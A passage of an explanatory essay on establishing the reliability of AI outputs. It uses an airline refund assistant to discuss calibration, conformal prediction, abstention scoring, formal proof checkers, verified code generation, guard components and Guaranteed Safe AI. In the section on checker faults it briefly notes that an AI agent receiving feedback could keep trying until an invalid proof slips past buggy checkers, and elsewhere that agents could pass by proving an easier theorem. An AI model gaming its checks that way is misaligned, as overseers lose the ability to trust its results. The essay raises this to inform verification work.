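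Gutfraind and Bier preferred strategies that need no such probabilities. With bands, people must at least state how likely they think an event is, and a later incident can show that they were wrong. But a band chosen by experts is still a judgment, so the airline should use a measured rate where it can sample.

### Can software be almost correct?

Some computer scientists object to building software around any error rate. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) argues that programs are useful only if they are "correct or very close to correct", and wants to combine AI with formal specifications and proofs. Meyer also points out that if a system has 1,000 modules that each work with probability 99.9%, and their failures are independent, all of them will work only 37% of the time.

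In a 2026 reply, Sepulveda-Jimenez supports the use of proof but rejects the assumption that modules fail independently. Engineers also design systems so that one failure does not bring down the rest. These points invalidate Meyer's exact calculation, but some of the worry remains. Without independence, the only safe upper limit on the chance that at least one module fails is the sum of their failure rates. For an assistant with three steps that each fail once in a thousand uses, that limit is a useful 0.3%, but for 1,000 such modules it is 100%, which rules out nothing.

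The same reply proposes a definition of "ε-correctness", where ε is a small error probability. The definition extends Hoare logic, a system for proving that if one condition holds before a program runs, another will hold afterwards. Ordinary correctness covers every input that meets the first condition, while ε-correctness concerns how reliably the program works over a distribution of inputs. A program can therefore fail on some inputs and still meet its specification.

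This definition gives "almost correct" a precise meaning, and Sepulveda-Jimenez is right that much useful software is almost correct in this sense. But the airline must still prove or measure the value of ε. The definition also makes correctness depend on who uses the program. A proof that the refund program counts 90 days correctly still holds when the customers are different, but the assistant's error rate may change.

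Even an accurate failure rate describes the replies as a group. If the airline showed that only one reply in a thousand was wrong, a customer in Moffatt's position would still not know whether to rely on the reply on their screen. Methods such as conformal prediction try to provide a guarantee for individual answers.

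## Can a single answer carry its own guarantee?

The airline could help customers judge individual replies by showing a confidence level with each one, such as "95% likely to be right". These numbers are calibrated if they match how often the replies are right. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for other percentages.

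To be useful, a calibrated confidence score also has to be higher for right replies than for wrong ones. An assistant that is right 99% of the time could put "99%" on every reply and be perfectly calibrated, but customers couldn't tell which replies were wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model that is always wrong is calibrated if it always reports 0% confidence.

### Three ways to estimate confidence

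Developers can combine a model's token probabilities into a score if the model's provider discloses them. Pretraining tends to make these probabilities calibrated. After pretraining, the probability GPT-4 gave each option in a multiple-choice question closely matched how often that option was right. The match was poorer after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI data that Kalai and colleagues reproduce.

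In free text, a low probability may also reflect a choice of words. A model that has the right deadline might split its probability between "90 days" and "three months". *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six scores based on token probabilities could pick out false claims in long answers by three small models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, random guessing got 0.14 to 0.19, depending on the model. The best of the six scores, which tries to ignore differences in wording, got 0.24 to 0.37, and one of the others did no better than guessing.

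Developers can also look at how confident the model sounds, but this is a weak sign of accuracy. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones when they weren't asked to hedge, so about three-quarters of the wrong answers carried no warning. Given one right answer and one wrong one, someone who assumed the less confident-sounding answer was wrong would be correct about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When a question left out something essential, only 5.7% of answers mentioned the gap or the assumption behind the answer. In the same way, a refund assistant might answer "Can I still get my money back?" without asking which ticket the customer means.

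Training on human approval may be partly responsible. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

Asking a model for a number gives a finer score, but not necessarily an accurate one. Kalai and colleagues report that most models in mid-2025 had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models rate individual claims. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no ratings, and averaging five ratings worked better than using one. Larger models were not consistently better at rating claims than smaller ones.

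Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, it tends to give arbitrary answers that contradict one another, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains. Kalai and colleagues tested models that answered factual questions twice and withheld conflicting answers. The scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of all questions to 14%, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. Agreement was therefore a strong signal of correctness, but a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong.

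DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* cautions that repeated sampling mainly measures how consistently a model responds, rather than whether its knowledge is reliable. Ten matching replies can therefore all be wrong.

These tests used different models and questions, so they don't show which method is best. Most of the scores contain some information, but nobody could justify turning one into "95% likely to be right" without comparing it with real outcomes.

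### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction makes that comparison in a way that produces a guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted this established statistical method to free text. Their filter removes doubtful claims from an answer, so that everything left is correct with a chosen probability. If the airline allowed errors in 10% of filtered answers, it would proceed as follows:

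1. Draw 99 past questions at random and have the assistant answer them. These form the calibration set.
2. Split each answer into separate claims, usually with a language model.
3. Give each claim a confidence score, using any of the methods above.
4. Have an employee mark each claim as correct or incorrect.
5. For each answer, find the smallest threshold for which every claim that scores above it is correct.
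6. Sort the 99 thresholds and take the 90th smallest.
7. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above that threshold.

One of the 99 answers might contain these claims:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The airline offers bereavement fares | 0.95 | Yes |
| The customer must send a death certificate | 0.85 | Yes |
| The customer can apply after travelling | 0.60 | No |
| The application form is on the website | 0.40 | Yes |

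The false claim scores 0.60, so the smallest safe threshold for this answer is 0.60. That threshold also removes the correct claim about the form. An answer with no false claims gets a threshold of zero.

The airline takes the 90th threshold because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. The 99 old questions and one new one are exchangeable if every order of the 100 is equally likely, as it would be for random draws from the same source. In that case, the new answer's smallest safe threshold, though still unknown, is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 thresholds. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, it is no higher than the airline's threshold, so every claim the filter keeps is correct. Ties can only raise this probability.

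The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score. It would hold even with a random score, but the filter would then remove many more correct claims.

If 99% of the replies already contain no false claim, a 90% guarantee achieves nothing, because nearly all of the 99 thresholds, including the 90th, are zero and the filter removes nothing. To improve on 99%, the airline has to choose a smaller error allowance, which requires more labelled replies. An allowance of one in 1,000 requires at least 999. With exactly 999, the airline must use the largest threshold, so a single high-scoring false claim would determine how strictly the filter treats every later reply.

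Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers from GPT-4, a model that is now out of date. They used 50 prompts from each of three datasets: requests for short biographies, real questions from Google users, and mathematics problems. They scored each claim by generating five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many contained the claim.

| Dataset | Fully correct before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
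|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25–30% | About 80% | About half |
| Google questions (Natural Questions) | 78% | About 93% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the filter removed a birth date and three award nominations but kept the mention of his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

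The researchers repeatedly split each dataset at random, set a threshold on one half and tested it on the other. On average the results closely matched the target, but the standard deviation between splits was about nine percentage points. The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new questions, so an airline that happened to draw 99 easy questions for calibration would set its threshold too low. With 99 questions and a 90% target, the random draw of calibration questions would produce a standard deviation of about three points.

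### Does the guarantee hold for every kind of question?

The 90% is also an average over everything customers ask. If 2% of questions concern bereavement fares, the guarantee could hold even if every bereavement reply still contained a false claim, as long as about 92% of the other replies contained none. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found a milder version of this problem in filtered biographies, which were correct substantially less often when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data.

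Ideally, the 90% would apply to each question. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) restates a known result that no method can achieve this exactly without strong assumptions. The airline can count errors only across many replies, and it rarely sees the same question in the same circumstances twice. But it can get a guarantee for each of several groups of questions that it defines in advance, such as those about bereavement, cancellations and delays.

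Cherian and colleagues also let the promised probability vary. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine and got a four-sentence answer. With a fixed 90% guarantee, the filter deleted nearly all of it. Their method kept almost the whole answer and reported a 63% probability that what it kept was entirely correct. The method is designed to keep at least 70% of the claims, and on medical questions it reported probabilities between 50% and 85%. Among similar questions, answers with a reported probability of 70–80% should be entirely correct 70–80% of the time. In tests, the reported probabilities were well calibrated.

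This comes closest to an answer with its own guarantee, because each answer has its own number. But that number still describes a group of similar answers, and a patient can do little with 63% except ask a doctor.

With better scores, a strong guarantee removes fewer claims from an answer. Cherian and colleagues increased the average share of claims kept under a 90% guarantee from 24% to 39% by learning how best to combine four scores.

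Rubashevskii and colleagues kept the promised probability fixed and adjusted the threshold to the question. They trained a small network to predict from the question how strict the threshold should be, then calibrated the adjusted scores on separate data. When questions about inventions and landmarks shared one threshold, answers about inventions were correct more often than the target, and answers about landmarks less often. The adjusted thresholds brought both topics close to the target. The formal guarantee still held only on average over all questions, and the researchers needed several hundred labelled answers per topic. An airline with 1,000 bereavement questions a month could collect that many, and calibrating those questions separately would be sensible.

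### When conditions change

Questions stop being exchangeable when the new ones differ systematically from the calibration set. A strike might bring thousands of unusual questions, or the airline might switch to a new model. Chen and colleagues tested how such changes affected models that answered using reference texts. In one test, they set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a much smaller model. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, and on mathematics problems it fell far below.

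The researchers also replaced some of the correct claims in the test answers with believable false ones. As the share of false claims rose from 10% to 50%, correctness dropped sharply. Adding enough such claims to the calibration set brought correctness back to the target, but left many more answers empty. Because these false claims were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often a change this large would happen in practice. An airline could check for such a change by labelling a few new replies each week, and recalibrate if errors became more common.

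The guarantee also depends on who labels the claims. If the employee who marks the 99 answers goes by an old deadline, the filter will guarantee agreement with that deadline and not with the current policy. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by crowd workers. They chose to count subjective statements as correct, but not unverifiable ones. Later, Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to label claims, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano after comparing its labels with human ones. Using a model makes it much cheaper to label thousands of claims, but the guarantee then covers only agreement with that model's labels.

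### Correct but nearly empty answers

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. Suppose the filter deletes everything in 40% of replies. The airline could then meet its 90% target even if one in six of the remaining replies contained a false claim, because those would make up only 10% of the total. Customers who received a non-empty answer would have less protection than the 90% suggests.

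Chen and colleagues found that at high targets, many answers had little or nothing left. They therefore recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for systems that search several times before answering. More encouragingly, Chen and colleagues found that small models that judge whether a reference text supports a claim did at least as well as language models' confidence ratings, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

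A partial answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true. In the bereavement example, a threshold of 0.60 keeps the claims that the airline offers bereavement fares and requires a death certificate, but removes the claim that the customer must apply before they travel. The original method evaluates each claim independently, so it cannot detect that an essential one is missing. For a refund question, it would often be better to give no answer and pass the customer to an employee. Filtering can also disrupt reasoning, because a later step may make no sense without an earlier one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning.

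### When should a model decline to answer?

Researchers call it abstention when a system declines to answer. A system that abstains often enough can avoid errors completely. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never invent a fact, but most customers would find it of little use.

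How often a model should abstain depends on what errors cost. In the earlier example, a wrong refund reply cost about 41 dollars on average. If an employee paid 25 dollars an hour can answer in three minutes, abstaining costs 1.25 dollars. The assistant should then answer only when its chance of being wrong is below about 3%.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstention. The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for an answer with factual errors. The researchers argue that developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, and so end up with models that guess.

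Two OpenAI models show how accuracy can favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them the questions from their consistency test, which come from the SimpleQA benchmark:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

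Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give zero for abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70% chance, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

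Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues extend this idea by stating the penalty in each question and using it in the main benchmarks, not just in separate tests for invented answers. An evaluator can then ask the same questions at several confidence thresholds and see whether the model abstains when it should, without requiring it to report its confidence as a percentage.

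### Would different scoring change models?

Models appear to respond to a stated penalty. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1 point, stating the rule in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The penalty also changed which methods looked worthwhile. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the consistency check, because it also withheld some right answers. Once the questions included the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At zero penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

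Even so, the models guessed too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores without the consistency check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A penalty makes abstaining score higher than a wrong answer, but a model still needs a good estimate of its chance of being right to abstain at the right times.

The experiment changed the models' instructions, not their training, so it doesn't show that new benchmark rules would lead developers to build different models. It's reasonable to predict that they would, but benchmark scores can't be the only influence on developers, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of the questions, while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Human raters would also still prefer confident answers if every benchmark changed its scoring.

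Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under a stated penalty may not do so on ordinary questions. Their scoring treats all errors alike and does not account for useful hedges, such as "probably 90 days, but check the policy before you book". An airline can write its own threshold into the assistant's prompt, but it would have to measure whether the assistant follows it.

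The airline can measure this fairly simply by counting the questions the assistant passes to employees and checking a random sample of the replies it still sends. If the assistant passed on 10% of the 50,000 questions, employees would need about 250 hours a month to answer them, compared with 2,500 hours to read every reply. Some replies would not need an employee or a confidence score, because a program can compare the deadline in a reply with the one in the current policy.

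## When can a checker settle whether an output is correct?

A program can compare the deadline in a reply with the one in the airline's current policy without any information about the model. If both are 90 days, the deadline in the reply is right, even if the model produced it by chance. The airline has then shown that the deadline in this one reply is correct without showing that the assistant is reliable.

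A checker is a separate program or procedure that accepts or rejects an output without relying on where it came from. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 221 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 13 and 17. To check a sorted list, a program confirms that no number is smaller than the one before it and that the list contains exactly the original numbers. Any list that passes is correctly sorted, even if it comes from the old model that failed half the time on lists of 50.

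On the hard refund question, 71% of the drafts the human reviewer accepted were wrong. A checker that never passes a wrong draft reduces that share to zero. An unreliable model then only wastes time and money, because more of its drafts fail. This works only if the checker has no faults, it tests the property people care about, and the model cannot change it.

### Propose, check, revise

A checker can also return the reason for a rejection, so that the model can revise its answer and try again. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop. The paper's tool translates a Rust program and its specification into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The specification becomes a theorem about the program, and AI agents try to prove it.

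One of the programs reverses the digits of a whole number and returns 0 if the result is too large to store. A proof has to cover all roughly four billion possible inputs, so the agent looked for an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program's loop runs. The invariant was essentially that continuing from the current step would still lead to the right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the proof in about two minutes, on its third official check.

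The agents had up to three hours and 40 official checks for each theorem. After a rejection they received Lean's error messages, and between official checks they could test ideas on scratch copies. They were not allowed to change the program or the theorem, and the system compared both with the originals byte by byte. It also rejected any proof that used assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Without these rules, an agent could have passed by proving an easier theorem.

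The agents proved all 1,325 theorems, at a median cost of $1.20. They needed one official check for 944 of the theorems, and never more than seven. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest known proofs in Verus, a different verification system. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Those proofs had been public for months, so the model may have seen some of them, but it needed the error messages or the extra attempts to solve the 31 problems it didn't solve on the first attempt.

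Revising against a weak check helped much less in the experiment Wu and colleagues describe, where most of the additional patches that passed the generated tests failed the withheld ones. A proof covers every input, so a model can't pass by handling only the inputs the tester chose.

### A proof that looked wrong

Mathematics is the strongest case for checking outputs, because mathematicians often want to know that a precise statement is true, which is exactly what a proof checker can establish. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, together with a version in Lean. The conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ, where only remainders after division by a large constant p matter. It states that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, according to an abstract by the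 complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz (published in Aaronson 2026, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*). Roughly, this means that a fast method for finding such values would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems.

In *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post from the day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of OpenAI's new proofs had yet been understood by a human. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. A reviewer who judged it by plausibility might well have rejected it. But Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof, had accepted the formal version. Later that month, after studying the proof with several colleagues, Moshkovitz gave talks explaining its main construction.

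According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, and the three it withdrew all came from a group without Lean proofs. One of the three, on the Hodge conjecture, was withdrawn because of a sign error. Three is a small number, but a proof checker would catch that kind of mistake.

### What exactly did Lean check?

Lean certifies the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the accompanying paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up. One lemma in the written version bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean version is weaker because it needs five, and its proof is different.

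They also give a simpler example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof was valid, but the original argument was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on Lean, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check the written proof.

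A verified theorem may also not be the one people had in mind. OpenAI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean version matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted it as settling the first half of the Millennium Prize problem, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on the Columbia University mathematics department's website, objects that the official problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties. Lean cannot settle this dispute because both sides could accept every step as valid and still disagree about what the prize problem requires.

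### Faults in the checker

Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers repaired a fault in the kernel that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, even a false one. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check on certain unused parameters. Lean's normal input stage makes that check, so the fault mattered only when a program sent definitions straight to the kernel.

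A second checker can accept the same false proof as the first, even if it was written independently. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker by another developer. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the same file exploited both.

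Using two independent checkers is still good protection against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs at once. It is weaker protection against anyone who can keep trying until an invalid proof gets past both, and an AI agent that receives feedback from the checkers could do this without anybody intending it. Even so, examining and repairing a small kernel is much easier than reading the roughly one million lines of Lean code in the Yang–Mills proof.

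### Programs that come with proofs

In verified code generation, a model writes a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. In the first results from a benchmark called Vericoding, all the tested models combined solved 82.2% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44.3% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports. A later benchmark showed where the difficulty lay. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested ten models on about 1,000 problems from programming competitions. The best of them, GPT-5.5, had these results:

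| Task | Solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Write the program from a description | 97.51% |
| Write the specification from a description | 57.16% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.82% |
| Do all three from a description | 6.76% |

The 1,325 theorems that Serbanuta and colleagues proved five months later come from this benchmark. The team used a newer model and allowed repeated attempts, so the results aren't directly comparable, but writing proofs is clearly no longer the main obstacle for problems like these. However, their agents were given the specifications, and the researchers don't yet know how well the method will work when they have to write a customer's specifications from scratch.

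Their evidence also depends on steps that nobody has proved. The theorems are about Lean translations of the Rust programs. The researchers ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases and found no disagreement with the originals, which is strong evidence but not proof that the translations are faithful. Test suites could validate only 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications, so an AI agent reviewed the rest, checking only a sample in some groups.

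Writing a good specification is difficult even for experts. Xie and colleagues therefore tested theirs with wrong answers that a complete specification should reject. They produced these by running deliberately faulty programs and by altering correct outputs. The tests exposed 60 incomplete specifications. One task was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or to return −1 if the number was absent. Its specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

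*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents formal specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. One problem concerned a plotting program that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's boundary and each side of the boundary to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a boundary that was far too large would pass.

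In one study, about a quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed the hidden tests still failed on some input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the most common fault was that they covered only part of the required behaviour.

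A "verified" label can mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that generates code through Dafny, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on a simple benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what their result should be, so the verifier had only checked things like whether the program would finish. Only 1.9% linked the result to a separately defined specification. The researchers blame the way people report such results, not the system, whose standard prompt had not asked for a statement of the intended result.

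Even a link to a specification doesn't help much if the specification is weak. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 passes, even when the list is 5, 3 and 7. In their system, which always requires a link, 11.5% of verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

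A specification can also omit practical needs. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems. After conversion to Python, only six passed the original competition's tests. Another 44 were too slow, and two used too much memory. The specifications required correct answers but did not limit running time.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) argues that proofs will move human review from long programs to specifications of perhaps 25 lines. Reviewers would have much less to read, and the results above support focusing human effort on specifications. But a short specification can still be hard to get right, as the reactor's rule about "controlled variables" showed.

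### Checking part of a refund reply

The refund assistant's output is harder to check than a program because the correct reply depends on what the customer meant. The airline can still check parts of it. If the model first turns each message into a short form with a booking number, refund type and travel date, an ordinary program can look up the booking, apply the policy and calculate the amount from the fare table. The program can then block any reply that gives a different amount or deadline.

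| Part of the reply | What can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Refund amount | A program with the booking and fare table | Whether the customer meant that booking |
| Deadline | A program with the current policy | Whether someone has kept the policy record up to date |
| Rule that applies | A program with the completed form | Whether the model filled in the form correctly |
| Advice on what to do next | A person | Whether that person understood the situation |

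This is a partial checker. If it works, the airline can guarantee that the amount is correct for the details on the form, but not that the form describes the customer's situation. A customer might write, "We couldn't go because of my father." The father may have died, fallen ill or lost his passport, and each case may come under a different rule. If the model selects "bereavement", the reply could be wrong even if every later calculation is correct.

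The assistant could show the form to the customer and ask whether it is right. This helps because the customer knows what happened, while the program has the fares. It works less well for the refund type, since a grieving customer may not know how the airline's categories differ.

Partial checks can also make people overconfident. Suppose 400 of the month's 1,000 wrong replies give a wrong amount or deadline, and the other 600 misunderstand the customer. The checker removes all 400, but the remaining 600 contain correctly calculated amounts, so the airline may be tempted to label them "checked". The label should state what the program compared, for example "amount checked against the fare for this booking".

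### Building assurance around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby propose using checks like these as the basis for assuring systems that contain AI. In their "dependability perspective", engineers put simpler components, or guards, around the model to detect and contain its failures. In the "trustworthiness perspective", developers try to justify confidence in the model itself through careful training, internal guardrails and testing.

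The two perspectives differ in how much assurance "credit" they give the model. A pure dependability approach gives it none, so the argument for the whole system must hold even if the model behaves badly, as with the wrapper that limits daily refunds. The argument depends on the model's good behaviour in a pure trustworthiness approach, which gives the model full credit. Bloomfield and Rushby compare their approach with earlier methods for using commercial software of unknown quality in critical systems, where engineers couldn't inspect the software's development either.

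They favour the dependability end but accept that most systems will need both. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate the other vehicles, which a conventional program can't easily do from camera images. So the guard may need its own model, and the engineers then have to limit how much depends on that model. One guard can protect another, with simpler and better understood components at each step, until the last guard is conventional software.

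Refund advice has a similar problem because a guard has to interpret language to detect a misunderstanding. The airline can therefore limit payments without assuming the model is reliable, but it has to assume some reliability when it relies on the model's advice. A measured failure rate is one way to justify that assumption. Requiring guards for everything would effectively rule out the advice service, while trusting the model with payments would be an unnecessary risk.

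### A second model as the checker

The easiest check to add is a second language model. Like a second human reviewer, it may pass errors that look right, because it probably learned from much of the same text as the first model and uses the same policy documents.

Even a small overlap matters. Suppose each model gets 2% of questions wrong, and a wrong reply gets through only if both are wrong. If p is each model's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

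p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the two models' errors are independent, ρ is zero and about 20 wrong replies out of the month's 50,000 get past the second model. That number rises to 118 at a correlation of 0.1 and 510 at 0.5. The airline can't work out the correlation from the two error rates alone, so it has to check a sample of the replies the second model approved and count how many are wrong.

The airline could use a model from another developer, which may reduce the overlap but doesn't remove it if both models read the same outdated page. A better approach is to ask the second model for something a program can verify, such as a quote of the policy sentence that supports the reply. The program could confirm that the current policy contains the sentence, but whether the sentence supports the reply would still be a matter of judgment.

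Ma and colleagues used models as auditors. When a patch relied on existing functions, their system wrote assumptions about how those functions behave. Other models then searched for inputs that would violate the assumptions, and the system ran the real function on each input. One confirmed violation was enough to reject an assumption, so nobody had to trust the auditor's opinion. Finding no violation was only weak evidence for an assumption, because the auditors might all have overlooked the same case.

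### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using checkers for AI systems that act in the physical world. In this design, a world model describes what an output would cause, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the output meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system proposes a schedule for a country's power stations. The world model would describe how electricity flows through the grid, and the specification might require that no line carry more than its limit. The operator would use the schedule only if the verifier could show that the schedule met this requirement for every plausible level of demand.

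Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from supporters of the proposal, collects more specific objections. The main one is that a proof about a model of the world isn't a proof about the world. One critic, Andrew Dickson, points out that the guarantees for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only whether its software would run as designed, not the landing itself or a software failure caused by a defective transistor.

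The reply accepts that the guarantees depend on the world model but argues that the model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, the model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating. Engineers can monitor the system and switch to a simpler backup controller if events depart from the model's predictions. The verifier may then only have to show that, for a short time ahead, the backup could still bring the system back to safety. The reply adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit.

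Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the world model's assumptions do, and monitoring can reveal when they fail. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* was therefore wrong to think that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The commenter also called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

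The doubt about feasibility is harder to answer. A world model that allows for every possible event would be safe to rely on, but the verifier could approve almost nothing. A narrower model is more useful but might omit something that happens, and no proof can rule that out. This may be manageable for a power grid, because engineers understand its physics well. For refund advice, the world model would have to predict how a customer will understand a reply and what they will do next.

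The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning strand and would instead expand the mathematical tools, originally meant for controlling physical systems, to areas such as software and hardware verification (ARIA, 2025). ARIA later reported in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme's applications would focus mainly on cybersecurity. Its revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, describes an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents could use to produce formally verified work.

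ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI. The change is a sensible response to the recent results in mathematics and verified code, and software usually requires fewer assumptions about the physical world. But it moves the programme away from the cases that critics doubted most. ARIA still lists grid balancing and clinical trial design among possible demonstrations. Either would be a better test of whether a world model can be conservative enough to trust and still precise enough to use.

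## How can degrees of confidence be argued and recorded?

The airline could now have several kinds of evidence about its refund assistant: checks on a random sample of replies, results from a program that compares deadlines and amounts with the airline's records, and the wrapper's limit on what the assistant can pay out. Someone still has to explain what conclusion this evidence supports and how confident anyone should be in it.

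Engineers give that explanation in an assurance case. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the practice to Britain in the 1970s, when a government committee found that prescribing particular safety measures encouraged companies to comply without thinking. The rules also took so long to pass that they were often outdated when they took effect. Britain began to require companies to assess their own risks and explain why their controls were adequate. Offshore oil operators, railways and the defence sector later adopted these "safety cases".

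### A small case for the refund assistant

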